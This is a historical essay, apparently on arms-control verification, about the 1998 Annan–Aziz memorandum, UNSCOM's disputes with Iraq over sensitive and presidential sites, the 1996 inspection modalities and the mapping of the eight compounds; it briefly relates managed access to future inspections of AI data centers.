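# The 1998 Annan–Aziz Memorandum and the Inspection of Iraq's Presidential Sites

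## The dispute over inspecting Iraq and the February 1998 memorandum

The Annan–Aziz memorandum is a short agreement about weapons inspections in Iraq. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Iraq's Deputy Prime Minister, Tariq Aziz, signed it in Baghdad on 23 February 1998, when American and British air strikes seemed only days away. It allowed UN inspectors to enter eight presidential compounds that Iraq had closed to inspection, provided that diplomats accompanied them. The inspectors made one full round of visits, in March and April 1998.

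A state can have legitimate reasons to keep outsiders out of a building, but the same secrecy would also hide a violation. This problem lay behind the 1998 agreement. One answer is managed access, a form of inspection in which the host may shield unrelated secrets but must let inspectors determine whether it is complying. The same problem will arise in inspections of the data centers where companies train AI models, which hold commercial and sometimes military secrets. How well the 1998 rules addressed it depends first on what access the inspectors were already entitled to and what Annan gave Iraq in exchange for opening the sites.

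### What the Security Council required of Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) then set the terms of a formal ceasefire. The Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace and lets the Council bind a state against its will and, if need be, authorize force. Iraq had to accept "unconditionally" the destruction or removal of its chemical and biological weapons and of its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to give up any attempt to acquire nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare what it owned and where. The ban on Iraqi exports, above all oil, would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this.

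The Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out all the inspections except the nuclear ones. It assigned those to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated agency in Vienna that already checked civilian nuclear plants around the world. Both were to inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM chose, so Iraq could not limit inspections to the sites on its own list.

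Iraq tested this almost at once, turning inspectors away from a site in June 1991, according to a United Nations chronology. The UN Security Council responded that August with *Resolution 707 (1991)*, demanding "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to all areas, facilities, equipment, records and vehicles that the inspectors wished to see. It also told Iraq to stop hiding, moving or destroying anything connected with the forbidden weapons. In September a team of inspectors spent four days in a parking lot because Iraq would not let it leave with documents it had found. In a statement about the team's detention on 24 September, the Council's President reiterated that UNSCOM was the sole judge of which documents, sites and materials were open to inspection, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. In resolution 715, adopted that October, the Council approved plans for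 long-term monitoring, left the choice of further sites with UNSCOM, and again demanded that Iraq meet its obligations unconditionally.

The absolute wording had a practical reason. Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had a strong incentive to keep some. If it could exempt a building, it could hide banned items there, and if it could delay inspectors at the gate, it could take the items out the back. This mattered more as the years went on, because inspectors came to search more for documents than for missiles, and one person can quickly carry a box of files out of a building. Diamond and Leklem's *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* reports that by the winter of 1997, UNSCOM wanted to search the presidential compounds for documents and computer data that it believed Iraq had hidden there.

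### The crisis of November 1997 to February 1998

The Council split over Iraq before Iraq stopped cooperating. On 23 October 1997 it threatened to restrict the travel of Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections, but China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003) lists the vote as ten to none. Six days later Aziz wrote to the Council demanding that UNSCOM's American staff leave Iraq. Perhaps he took the abstentions as a sign that the Council would do little. UNSCOM's Executive Chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, suspended operations the same day, saying that no country had the right to dictate the nationality of his staff (United Nations 1997). On 12 November the Council imposed the travel restrictions, this time unanimously. Iraq expelled the Americans, and Butler (1997) told the Council that he was withdrawing most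 of the other staff. A Russian initiative brought the inspectors back later that month.

The inspectors began asking to see the palaces almost as soon as they returned, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Butler went to Baghdad in mid-December to find out where Iraq stood. The United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) contains his account. Aziz told him that inspectors could not enter presidential and "sovereign" sites, or fly over them, under any circumstances. Butler asked whether special arrangements might meet Iraq's concerns, and Aziz said that none could. Butler then asked for a map so that the Council could see how much land would be closed to inspection. Aziz replied that a map would help the United States bomb the sites. He called the position absolute, and confirmed it when Butler pressed him. He justified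 it by citing a statement of 3 December in which the Council's President had referred to respect for Iraq's national security, sovereignty and dignity, terms that the memorandum would later repeat.

The Council answered on 22 December that closing any site or category of sites was a clear violation of its resolutions. Iraq next objected to the inspectors themselves, announcing on 12 January 1998 that it would not admit a team led by Scott Ritter, an American whom it accused of spying. Nine of the team's sixteen members were American, by the Acronym Institute's count. Iraq kept the team from working on 13 January, the Council deplored this the next day, and Butler withdrew the team on 16 January.

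Butler returned to Baghdad on 19 January. The United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), in which he described the talks, records Aziz's reasons for refusing. Aziz said that the resolutions mentioned only sites in general, not presidential sites, so UNSCOM was reading a new right into the text. This argument is weak, because "any and all areas" includes palaces without naming them, and the Council had settled in 1991 who decided what to inspect. Aziz's other argument was better. He asked whether UNSCOM really thought that Iraq kept anthrax in the President's residences, and whether Iraq would not have moved it by now, with the whole world talking about those sites. This does not show that inspectors had no right to enter, but it raises a fair doubt about what they would find.

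Butler proposed that, if Iraq accepted the right to inspect, UNSCOM might use particular procedures for the buildings where the President lived and worked, and treat the rest of each compound under the existing rules for places Iraq called sensitive. Aziz asked instead to postpone the matter until a series of technical meetings on Iraq's weapons had produced their reports, which Inter Press Service expected by April. Butler refused. On 23 January he told the Council that if Iraq went on denying access, the UN might never learn the full truth about its weapons. *U.N. Program to Disarm Iraq in Peril, Chief Says*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, described his report as blunt.

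By mid-February, Diamond and Leklem report, the American-led force in and around the Gulf had grown to 400 combat aircraft, 20 warships and more than 30,000 troops. While it assembled, American officials first talked of coercing Iraq into opening its sites. As criticism of that plan mounted in late January, they talked instead of punishing Iraq by damaging its weapons plants and its ability to threaten its neighbors. Britain published a list of what it believed Iraq still had or had not accounted for, including ingredients for more than 200 tons of the nerve agent VX. The technical panels on VX and missile warheads, which met in early February, agreed with UNSCOM that Iraq had not supplied enough information to confirm that it had destroyed these weapons.

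However, nobody knew where any such weapons were, and this was the weakest point in the case for bombing. In *France and the crisis of the presidential sites in Iraq*, the French government argued that air strikes could not destroy weapons whose location was unknown, but would certainly end Iraq's participation in destroying any. Besides, only eight sites were in dispute, and inspectors were still working everywhere else.

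China, France and Russia, three of the five permanent members of the Security Council with a veto, opposed military action. Russia's President, Boris Yeltsin, said that it could lead to a world war. Accounts of France's exact position differ. Diamond and Leklem report that its foreign minister announced on 29 January that France would not oppose force, while Disarmament Diplomacy's *Conflict Narrowly Averted in Iraq* (1998) counts France among the implacable opponents. Outside the permanent five, Argentina, Australia, Canada and New Zealand all pledged some military help to the Americans.

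Envoys from France, Russia and the Arab League went to Baghdad and, according to France, got Iraq to accept access in principle, though not the terms. Iraq mainly distrusted UNSCOM. "UNSCOM is the adversary. It should not be the judge," Aziz said on 11 February. He wanted the Secretary-General to judge, together with experts and diplomats representing the Council. Annan left for Baghdad on 19 February, after the Council agreed to back the trip, and met President Saddam Hussein on the 22nd. Iraq then dropped its demands to limit which sites UNSCOM could enter and how long the inspections could last (most often reported as 60 days), both of which the United States had found wholly unacceptable. Annan and Aziz signed the memorandum on 23 February. Annan publicly credited the agreement to diplomacy backed by force, while Aziz credited Annan's goodwill and "not the American or the British build-up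 in the Gulf".

### The seven points

The text, which Annan (1998), in *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*, sent to the Council two days later, has seven numbered points and an annex that lists the eight sites. In outline:

1. Iraq reconfirmed that it accepted all relevant Council resolutions, and promised again to cooperate fully with UNSCOM and the IAEA.
2. The UN repeated its members' commitment to respect Iraq's sovereignty and territorial integrity.
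3. Iraq undertook to give inspectors immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access, and UNSCOM undertook to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about national security, sovereignty and dignity.
4. At the eight presidential sites, a Special Group of senior diplomats and of experts from UNSCOM and the IAEA would make all visits, under a Commissioner whom the Secretary-General would appoint.
5. Everywhere else, UNSCOM's existing procedures would continue to apply.
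6. Both sides would make the work more efficient and more transparent, so that UNSCOM could report quickly on whether Iraq had disarmed.
7. Annan would bring the lifting of sanctions to the Council's full attention.

Iraq got little from the last of these. Annan promised to raise the subject of sanctions, but the Council was under no new obligation to lift them. Point 4 was the new element, and Annan left its details to a separate set of rules, the Procedures, which he issued on 9 March. He chose Jayantha Dhanapala as Commissioner. Dhanapala was a Sri Lankan diplomat who had just taken charge of disarmament at the UN. Several parties could claim credit for the idea of special rules for these sites. Butler had suggested it in December and again in January, the French government thought that the mix of experts and diplomats was partly its own idea, and Aziz had asked for diplomats in his remark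 about the adversary and the judge.

Point 3 contains the bargain, and its two halves do not obviously fit together. Iraq might have a legitimate concern about what is behind a door that an inspector wants to open. On one reading, access is absolute and Iraq's concerns affect only how inspectors behave once inside. On another, a serious enough concern limits the access itself. The wording favors the first reading. Access is "unconditional", while UNSCOM promises respect "in the performance of its mandate", which assumes that UNSCOM does perform it. But the text does not define "legitimate", and Aziz had used the same three words in December to justify shutting inspectors out altogether.

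Hans Corell, the UN's chief lawyer, wrote the memorandum's first draft. In the United Nations' *Press Briefing by USG for Legal Affairs and UN Legal Counsel* (1998), he explained that the compounds included villas where Saddam Hussein might stay and where Iraq housed visiting heads of state. He said inspectors should show respect there because Iraqis regarded certain rooms as sacrosanct. When a reporter asked who would decide about documents found in such a place, Corell answered that there was no question that UNSCOM and the IAEA should be able to do their jobs. The French government said inspectors had an unconditional right of access, but one that "may be adapted" to Iraq's sovereignty and dignity.

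Whether an inspection conflicts with Iraq's concerns depends on which of the three is at stake. Dignity is a matter of conduct, and inspectors can search a whole palace while giving little or no offense. Security is different, because courtesy cannot protect the plans for the President's bodyguard once an inspector has seen them. Such secrets can be protected only by keeping something from the inspector, and the memorandum itself provided no method for doing that while still answering the inspector's question. Annan and Aziz included both commitments and left the detailed rules to deal with the conflict.

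Point 5 helped UNSCOM more than its wording suggests. In January Aziz had counted the headquarters of government ministries among the "sovereign" sites that were off limits. The annex lists eight compounds and no ministries, so the ordinary rules applied to the ministries again. According to the United Nations (1998) summary of a joint briefing on 26 February, when a reporter asked about the ministries, Corell answered "business as usual" and Butler cited point 5. The concession was therefore limited to those eight compounds, and Iraq could not extend it by calling another building presidential. The existing procedures still did not give UNSCOM unrestricted access. They included the 1996 rules for sensitive sites, and Butler said at the same briefing that the way Iraq applied those rules had hindered his work.

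### Whether Annan could narrow rights that the Council had created

UNSCOM was a subsidiary organ of the Security Council, which had acted under Chapter VII to give it the right to go anywhere in Iraq. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff, and nothing in resolutions 687, 707 or 715 gave him the power to negotiate that right away. If he had agreed with Aziz that some rooms were off limits, the agreement probably would not have bound the Council.

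Corell told reporters that he had taken care not to infringe on the Council's authority or word the text so that it forced the Council into a particular decision. Accordingly, the memorandum describes Iraq's promise of access as "in conformity with" the resolutions and requires the special procedures for the eight sites to be "in accordance with" them. When asked whether the memorandum had the force of law, Corell would say only that it contained language normally used in internationally binding documents. He said that, for the UN, the question was an internal constitutional one and was now in the Council's hands.

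The Council's members disagreed about whether the memorandum needed a resolution. In *Rifts open at UN over Baghdad deal*, Usborne (1998) reported that Britain and the United States were determined to have one that gave the memorandum legal backing, while Russia and China were not convinced it was necessary. Usborne's newspaper, *The Independent*, had noted that the Council was not obliged to respond formally. But a European official told the paper that no resolution had followed the Russian deal of November, which had quickly collapsed.

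The Council adopted resolution 1154 on 2 March 1998 by fifteen votes to none. The United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 1154 (1998), Stresses Any Violation of Its Obligations* (1998) contains the text and the debate. Again acting under Chapter VII, the Council endorsed the memorandum and described its earlier resolutions as "the governing standard of Iraqi compliance". That settles most of the legal question, because Annan could not have narrowed the Council's rights without its agreement. The Council accepted a special procedure for using those rights at eight sites, but its earlier resolutions had the better claim if they ever conflicted with the memorandum.

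Despite this legal answer, the memorandum made a real change. Before February, an UNSCOM team had the legal right to enter a palace by itself. Afterwards it had to bring diplomats it had not chosen, under a Commissioner whom Annan had appointed. An inspector who left the diplomats behind would have broken an arrangement that the Council had just endorsed. That is a condition in the everyday sense, despite the word "unconditional" in point 3. The Council also endorsed the memorandum a week before it saw the detailed rules. In resolution 1154 it only asked Annan to report on them once they were final.

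### What the Council threatened

In the resolution, the Council also warned that any violation by Iraq of its duty to give access "would have severest consequences". Members had spent days discussing what this should mean, and most of the debate on 2 March was about "automaticity", that is, whether a violation would by itself authorize an attack or whether the Council would first have to meet and decide.

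China's ambassador said he still had misgivings about possible abuse of the resolution, and that it did not automatically authorize force. Russia's ambassador said the Council would consider and decide on any further action. Brazil's ambassador said the sponsors had given assurances that they did not intend the resolution to authorize force automatically, and that only the Council could determine whether the 1991 ceasefire still held. Even the ambassador of Japan, which sponsored the draft with Britain, said it did not address the question of automatic authorization. Britain's ambassador emphasized the warning, promising "the severest of consequences" if Iraq broke the agreement. The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, said after the vote that the issue had never been the eight sites and that "the principle was access."

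President Clinton had already given a different view of who would decide, saying on 23 February that if Iraq broke its word, everyone would understand that the United States had "the unilateral right to respond" when, where and how it chose. Annan suggested on American television on 8 March that the United States would need some sort of consultation with other members before striking. The White House answered the next day, in remarks quoted by the Acronym Institute, that it had already held very high-level consultations with all of them. Fifteen governments had voted for the same sentence, but within a week at least two incompatible accounts of it were in circulation. Iraq could not be sure that refusing inspectors entry to a palace would bring bombing, or that the United States would wait for the Council's permission.

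### First reactions

Butler, who had proposed something similar, welcomed the agreement. He told reporters on 26 February that it strengthened UNSCOM because it opened sites that Aziz had called absolutely off limits. He rejected the word "chaperons" for the diplomats, saying that they would observe the conduct of both sides and that an UNSCOM technical expert would lead the inspection team. He thought the "thumbprints" of Annan and Saddam Hussein on the document mattered more than its fine print. Inter Press Service reported that some UN officials were puzzled about the line of authority between Butler and Dhanapala, who would run the visits but report to the Council through Butler.

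Clinton accepted the deal but had little faith in it. He said it would let UNSCOM do its job "if fully implemented – and that is the big if", and he kept American forces in the Gulf until inspectors could test it. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright came to view it more favorably after Butler's briefing because she believed he had kept operational control.

Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, harshly criticized the accord. "It is always possible to get a deal if you give enough away," he said, and he complained that Annan was now making the decisions. The Republican chairmen of the foreign affairs committees in both houses also objected, while the party's leaders in the House of Representatives preferred to wait and see. Richard Gephardt, the House Democratic leader, thought the accord "gets everything we wanted".

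Diamond and Leklem reported that critics, including former UNSCOM inspectors, took the agreement as proof that Iraq's campaign to discredit the inspectors had succeeded. Iraq had spent months calling UNSCOM's staff spies and bullies, and the UN had now agreed to send diplomats to watch them. Some American officials were just as skeptical of Saddam Hussein, but thought the United States would find it easier to win support for force if he broke an agreement he had made with Annan himself. Aziz told Iraqi television on 25 February that Iraq had made "excellent political gains".

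At Butler's briefing, a reporter had asked how an inspection could be a surprise when it involved so many people. The United Nations summary of his reply covers the categories of sites and the procedures for each, but includes no answer to her question.

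## Which places counted as sensitive or presidential

By February 1998, the rules for an inspection depended on the kind of place being inspected. Inspectors could search an ordinary factory or army camp more or less freely. If Iraq declared a place sensitive, they had to follow rules from June 1996. At the eight presidential sites, they now had to come as part of the Special Group, with diplomats.

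It therefore mattered a good deal who decided which category a place belonged to. If the host country can add a building to a protected category while inspectors are standing outside, even mild restrictions may let it hide something. The same restrictions do much less harm if they apply only to a fixed list of places.

### The 1996 modalities

In June 1996 UNSCOM sent a team to six places that it associated mainly with the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard, the army units closest to the regime. Iraq refused entry to four of them on grounds of national security. It still refused the day after the Security Council unanimously demanded access, according to UNSCOM's report in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996). The Council then sent Rolf Ekéus to Baghdad. Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, ran UNSCOM until Butler replaced him in July 1997.

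Ekéus (1996) reported in *Lettre datée du 24 juin 1996* that Aziz wanted safeguards before Iraq would open ministries, places connected with state security and certain military installations. Ekéus and Aziz signed a joint statement on 22 June in which Iraq promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to all sites, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. The 1998 memorandum repeated these promises in nearly the same words.

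The joint statement contained no special procedure for sensitive sites. Ekéus worked one out with Aziz and issued it himself as "modalities for the inspection of sensitive sites", which he said would apply to a very limited number of places. UNSCOM wrote in its chronology that its Chairman "establishes" these modalities, whereas it described the joint statement as agreed by both sides. Iraq later called the modalities an agreement too.

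Under the modalities, Iraq could declare a site sensitive when an inspection team arrived. It then had to freeze all movement inside while the team waited for a senior Iraqi official, after which at most four inspectors could enter. According to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the Iraq Inquiry's official British investigation of the 2003 war, Ekéus later said that the arrangement involved some delay but left inspectors in control of the entrances and exits, with helicopters watching from above. He reasoned that a delay does no harm if nothing can leave in the meantime. That is roughly true of missiles but much less true of documents, which someone can burn inside the site.

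Ekéus took a stricter view of what counted as a legitimate concern than the agreement did. According to the United Nations (1996) summary of his press briefing on the agreement, he did not accept hiding banned items as a legitimate concern. He also said that his inspectors had strict instructions to look only for what their mandate covered. But he admitted that he faced a dilemma, because the organizations that protected the head of state and his family were also managing the concealment of weapons. Iraq named five bodies whose sites it considered sensitive: its general intelligence service, its general security service, the Special Security Organization, the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard. UNSCOM suspected several of these of hiding weapons, and in September 1997, after some fifteen months of denials, Iraq admitted that members of the Special Republican Guard had helped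 to safeguard banned material. The sensitive sites therefore included some of the places that UNSCOM most wanted to search.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*, a short note that the department declassified in 2011, Ekéus accepted the modalities because he thought he had no other way to make Iraq comply. He argued that he had obtained Iraq's commitment to inspections at any site, along with some additional rights over documents. The note concludes that Iraq then used the rules to delay and limit access.

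Ekéus told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that every member of the Council welcomed the modalities except the United States and Britain. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, explained in a 2004 book, which the inquiry quotes, that the Americans and some others felt the modalities restricted rights the Council had laid down without limits. He wrote that the Iraqis certainly saw them that way too.

The argument was still going on years later, in an exchange of letters between Ekéus and Daniel Byman. Byman had written that UNSCOM agreed to avoid certain sensitive sites. Ekéus replied that he had secured access to all sites, including sensitive ones. Byman cited a 1999 magazine article in which Butler said the deal let Iraq "severely restrict" access wherever it declared a site sensitive. Ekéus was right that the 1996 agreement exempted no site. But the American objection did not depend on an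 exemption, because limiting the team to four and making it wait at the gate still reduced access.

### How Iraq applied the rules

The first test came within a month. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Bars U.N. Arms Experts From Entering ‘Sensitive Site’* reported that Iraq let Nikita Smidovich, the chief inspector, into one site it considered vital to national security but would not let him approach another. Iraq had stopped his team on the road, saying the route passed through "presidential areas". Ekéus seems to have thought his rules covered such places, since he told the British inquiry that sensitive sites included the presidential palaces. Iraq was now calling them presidential instead of sensitive, and applying no rules to them.

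Aziz blamed confusion on both sides and arranged a visit for 21 July, though not under UNSCOM's standard procedures. The site turned out to be a transport and communications facility of the Special Republican Guard. The Iraqis acknowledged that some vehicle movements nearby might have looked suspicious, but said the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars about the size and shape of Scud missiles.

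UNSCOM's October 1997 report describes three incidents in five days that September in which the rules failed. On the 13th Iraq did not freeze movement at a site it had declared sensitive, and the four inspectors who got in found evidence that someone had moved or removed documents. Surveillance from the air was also disrupted when someone manhandled a member of UNSCOM's staff aboard one of its own helicopters as he tried to photograph vehicles moving inside the site. Two days later Iraq again failed to freeze a site. On the 17th a team waited 50 minutes outside a building in central Baghdad for a senior official to arrive. During the wait, the inspectors filmed people moving files, burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a nearby river. UNSCOM concluded that this had invalidated the inspection.

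Within two weeks Iraq also stopped teams on their way to three other places, which it called "presidential/residential" sites. The chief inspector offered to follow the modalities, but Iraq still refused. Butler protested to Aziz that he could not accept a class of "sensitive-sensitive" sites that inspectors could never enter.

These were a small share of UNSCOM's inspections. Visiting teams carried out more than 170 between April and October 1997, and resident monitors carried out more than 700. According to the report, Iraq did not hinder most of them. UNSCOM answered that some sites mattered more than others and that it needed access to those. This seems right, because a country that is hiding something has good reason to cooperate everywhere else.

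UNSCOM also had a way of protecting Iraq's secrets that did not depend on categories of site. At a United Nations briefing in November 1997, Charles Duelfer, Butler's American deputy, said the Executive Chairman decided about each site individually, balancing Iraq's real security concerns against the need for access. This method is more flexible than a list, and the host cannot exploit it by relabelling a building, but the host has to trust the inspectors' judgment, and Iraq was accusing them of spying.

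### The changes of December 1997

When Butler went to Baghdad in December, he told Aziz that the modalities "had not worked". Aziz agreed to three changes, which Butler described in his United Nations letter of 17 December:

- More than four inspectors could enter. The chief inspector and the senior Iraqi official present would settle the number each time, in proportion to the size and complexity of the site.
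- Iraq would shorten the delays at the gate and at road checkpoints on the way.
- As soon as Iraq declared a site sensitive, the chief inspector could go in with an Iraqi escort to make sure that nobody moved or burned anything.

The last change was probably the most useful, because UNSCOM already required Iraq to freeze the site and inspectors could now check that it did. Butler had also asked for a guaranteed right to photograph the site from outside and above while the team waited, but this is not among the points Aziz accepted.

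Butler reported the first results in his United Nations letter of 22 January 1998. Iraq had let in more than four inspectors on a few occasions, and entry was faster. Aziz said he had told the head of Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, which dealt with inspectors, to accompany any team that seemed likely to visit a sensitive site, along with two officials who could order the gates open.

Once inspectors were inside, Iraqi escorts delayed the work by questioning chief inspectors about their colleagues' nationality and expertise and about what they were looking for. In some clear instances, Iraqi staff had gone through the building ahead of the inspectors, possibly, Butler said, to "cleanse" it. He told Aziz that such measures could nullify the access Iraq had just granted. Aziz attributed the questions to natural curiosity after seven years of inspections, and said that when Iraq meant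 to block an inspection, it did so politically and took the consequences. Butler's account includes no reply from Aziz about the staff who went ahead.

The limit of four inspectors came from the 1996 modalities, not the rules for presidential sites, and Iraq had agreed to relax it two months before the memorandum. The Procedures that Annan issued in March 1998 set no ceiling on the number of experts. In the Special Group's report, which Annan (1998) forwarded to the Council in *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*, Duelfer put his team at about 71 inspectors from 17 countries. During the visits, Iraqi officials still regularly cited the 1996 modalities and argued that presidential sites deserved stricter ones.

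### Five categories

In December Aziz had also given Butler a classification of every place in Iraq, which the United Nations letter sets out:

| Category | What it included | Access Iraq offered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Factories, sites of the state arms industry, military camps and warehouses | Unrestricted |
| National security | Sites of the two Guards and of the intelligence and security agencies | Under the modalities, except for the most secret rooms |
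| Presidential and sovereign | Places where the head of state lived or worked, and the headquarters of ministries | None, on the ground or from the air |
| Civilian | Private homes and other civilian sites | Only if the owner agreed, and Iraq was reluctant to ask |
| Foreign | Foreign companies, embassies and diplomats' homes | UNSCOM would have to arrange it with them |

Only the first category was fully open. Aziz included in it all the sites where banned activities "had or may have taken place", which was circular, because an inspection is supposed to find those sites. The exception for the most secret rooms would have closed a smaller area inside the restricted one, perhaps where a security agency would keep its files.

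The restriction on civilian sites was arguably as serious as the one on palaces, though it drew less attention. UNSCOM's biggest haul of documents had come from a chicken farm. Iraq led inspectors to boxes of papers and material there in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programs, defected. Iraq had been hiding them since the autumn of 1991, most recently at the farm. According to UNSCOM's 1996 report, Iraq said it had burned other papers at a second farm a few days earlier. If inspectors had needed an owner's permission to search a farm, Iraq could have hidden its archive on one instead of in a palace. Butler expressed reservations about Iraq's claim that it had no authority over such places.

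The presidential and sovereign category had the vaguest definition. Aziz said that these places were associated with the presidency, were well known, and all had gates and high walls. But walls and guards also made UNSCOM want to look inside. In an interview published as Ekeus and Krasno (1998), Ekéus recalled that his photo analysts circled any location with a double fence. One of these was Al-Hakam, which Iraq described as a chicken feed plant and which proved to be its main biological weapons factory. On other occasions a helicopter crew checked and found an ordinary barracks. Inspectors therefore could not tell from a fence alone whether there was a legitimate reason to keep people out.

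### Residence or compound

By January Aziz was more precise, telling Butler that there were eight presidential sites in four provinces. He still refused to supply a map because he feared it would guide bombers.

Butler asked whether Iraq was closing to inspectors only the buildings where the President lived and worked, or also the warehouses and security facilities around them. Aziz replied that everything inside each compound's perimeter wall was closed. He also said it was wrong to speak of "palaces", because Iraq had only one Presidential Palace. Butler then suggested treating the residences separately and applying the sensitive-site rules to the rest of each compound.

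Butler's distinction makes sense given the reasons Iraq offered. A search of the President's bedroom might offend his dignity, but it is hard to see how a search of a garage 500 metres away would. The memorandum nevertheless protects whole compounds. Iraq gave up its claim to exclude inspectors but kept its own definition of a presidential site, so UNSCOM needed diplomats present to look into even a warehouse inside the wall.

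Defining a presidential site by its compound had some merit, because a wall is easy to find and hard to argue about. The estates were full of villas, any of which the President might use, so if the definition had relied on the word "residence", inspectors could have spent their days disputing what each building was for.

The drawback is that a building's protection then depends on its location rather than its use. The Republican Palace compound in Baghdad contained the headquarters of a military unit, the Presidential Battalion, with a helicopter pad and two sheds beside it. If the headquarters had been outside the compound, UNSCOM could have inspected it under the 1996 modalities.

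### The mapping mission

Before going to Baghdad, Annan wanted to know what the two sides were arguing about, so he sent a small team under Staffan de Mistura, a UN official, to survey the sites from 15 to 18 February 1998. De Mistura, who said he had three hours' notice, took two Austrian surveyors, and two UNSCOM specialists joined them in Iraq. The account below comes from the mission's report, which Annan sent to the Council on 27 February, and from the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Head of Technical Team's Mission* (1998).

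Iraq showed the team on its maps where the perimeter of each site ran. The surveyors then determined the perimeter's coordinates with two hand-held GPS receivers lent by UNSCOM. They flew over six of the sites by helicopter, but not Mosul and Basra, because of the military tension and because ground photographs would be enough there. They took 523 photographs from the air and the ground and entered as many buildings as they had time for. Iraq did not restrict their photography, although it had refused to hand over a map a month earlier.

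Three of the eight sites were in Baghdad: the Republican Palace, Radwaniyah and Sijood. The others were at Tikrit, Tharthar, Jabal Makhul, Mosul and Basra. The eight sites together covered about 31.5 square kilometres, of which Radwaniyah accounted for 17.8. Artificial lakes took up about a third of the total area. De Mistura counted about 1,058 structures, some of them temporary. They included guesthouses of up to 6,000 square metres, workers' cabins, garages, warehouses, offices and a few mosques. The Republican Palace had about 33,000 square metres of floor space.

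The mission's report gives the area of the smallest site as 0.8 square kilometres, while the summary of the press briefing gives 0.1. The report is probably the better source, because the mission calculated the areas from perimeters it had measured.

The team did not have time to plot the exact position of every building, and it was not searching for weapons. De Mistura told reporters that his UNSCOM colleagues had wondered whether the many air vents led to hidden basements, but that each vent they followed led to an open fire.

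A more important limit was that Iraq had defined the sites and the team had only measured them. The total was smaller than UNSCOM's earlier estimate, which worried reporters, and the United States had asked for clarification. De Mistura replied that his list included everything on UNSCOM's list and more, and that his team had been able to measure at the actual walls. A small figure was not necessarily bad for the inspectors. UNSCOM could have inspected any building Iraq left outside the perimeter under the ordinary rules, so if Iraq wanted to hide things, it would have had more reason to draw the boundaries too wide.

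### Boundary disputes in March and April

Duelfer reported that during the first inspections, after a good deal of surveying, his team changed the boundaries the mission had measured for four sites. He considered this a key accomplishment of the visits. He agreed on the new boundaries mostly with Amer Rashid, Iraq's oil minister, and the two men signed a note recording them.

Duelfer did not name the four sites he meant, but they were probably Radwaniyah, Tikrit, the Republican Palace and Sijood. The diplomats' part of the report that Annan forwarded mentions boundary or survey problems at those four and at Tharthar, but at Tharthar Iraq moved something other than the boundary line. At the Republican Palace and Sijood, the two sides settled the matter by taking GPS readings on the spot.

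These disagreements seem to have been about measurement. The surveyors had covered eight sites in four days, so it is not surprising that their lines did not always match the walls. At Tikrit, the second site on the schedule, both sides raised the adjustments at the start of the visit, which saved a lot of time. It also helped that Iraq had sent a minister who could agree to changes on the spot. With more junior officials, each correction might have waited for an answer from Baghdad.

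Tharthar was a harder case because air defence batteries stood near the edge of the site, and it was apparently unclear which side of the boundary they were on. Only the Special Group could approach them if they were inside, but if they were outside, UNSCOM could inspect them without diplomats, as ordinary military equipment.

Iraq was allowed to have anti-aircraft missiles, and it had an obvious reason not to want foreigners to record their locations. UNSCOM monitored the missiles because Iraq had tried to convert some for use against ground targets, as Ekéus and Krasno discussed. It tagged every missile and from time to time told Iraq to present certain numbers for checking. Ekéus said that inspectors did not need to know where Iraq deployed the missiles so long as they could count them.

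To avoid future confusion at Tharthar, the Iraqis offered to move the batteries further away, a sensible solution that apparently satisfied everyone. Still, it shows a limit of any protected area with a fixed boundary. The host controls both sides of the boundary and can change an object's status by driving it a few hundred metres. Here Iraq moved permitted weapons away from the protected area, but it could as easily move a truck full of documents into one.

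### Did the map contain the exemption or legitimize it?

In December 1997 Iraq claimed a category of sites closed to inspectors, which included the headquarters of every ministry, but gave no number of sites and no map. By the end of February it had accepted eight perimeters defined by coordinates. The change soon affected inspections. The Arms Control Association reported that in the second week of March UNSCOM carried out a series of short-notice inspections at sensitive locations, including its first visit to the Iraqi Ministry of Defense.

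The case against the map is based on what had happened since 1996. Ekéus issued the modalities as his own instructions and provided for a review of how well they worked. Yet when Butler wanted to change them, he negotiated the changes with Aziz. By March 1998, according to the Special Group, Iraqi officials were describing the modalities as an agreement with UNSCOM, and as a minimum from which Iraq should get better terms for presidential sites. Iraq had come to treat a concession as an entitlement and was asking for more. It had also responded to the category of sensitive sites by inventing "presidential areas" within a month. One could reasonably expect it to treat a list of presidential sites, which the Security Council had endorsed, in the same way.

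Iraq's refusals came before the special categories and led to them. Iraq had closed four of six sites to inspectors, and Ekéus wrote the modalities in response. The modalities gave Iraq a new argument for turning inspectors away. An official who did so before June 1996 was simply defying the Council, but afterwards he could say that the inspectors had come under the wrong rules.

The 1998 list improved on the modalities in one important respect by naming the presidential sites in an annex, which kept Iraq from adding more at will. Under the modalities, Iraq could declare a site sensitive when a team arrived, so the category grew whenever Iraq needed it to. On balance, the map probably limited Iraq's claim more than it legitimized it, at least outside the sites' walls. Inside them, the memorandum conceded more than Iraq's stated reasons justified, since it gave hundreds of garages, cabins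 and storerooms the same protection as the President's rooms. The limit would also last only as long as both sides worked from the same map, and Iraq refused to promise to tell UNSCOM when it changed a boundary.

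## Who chose the time of a visit, and what notice did to the first visits

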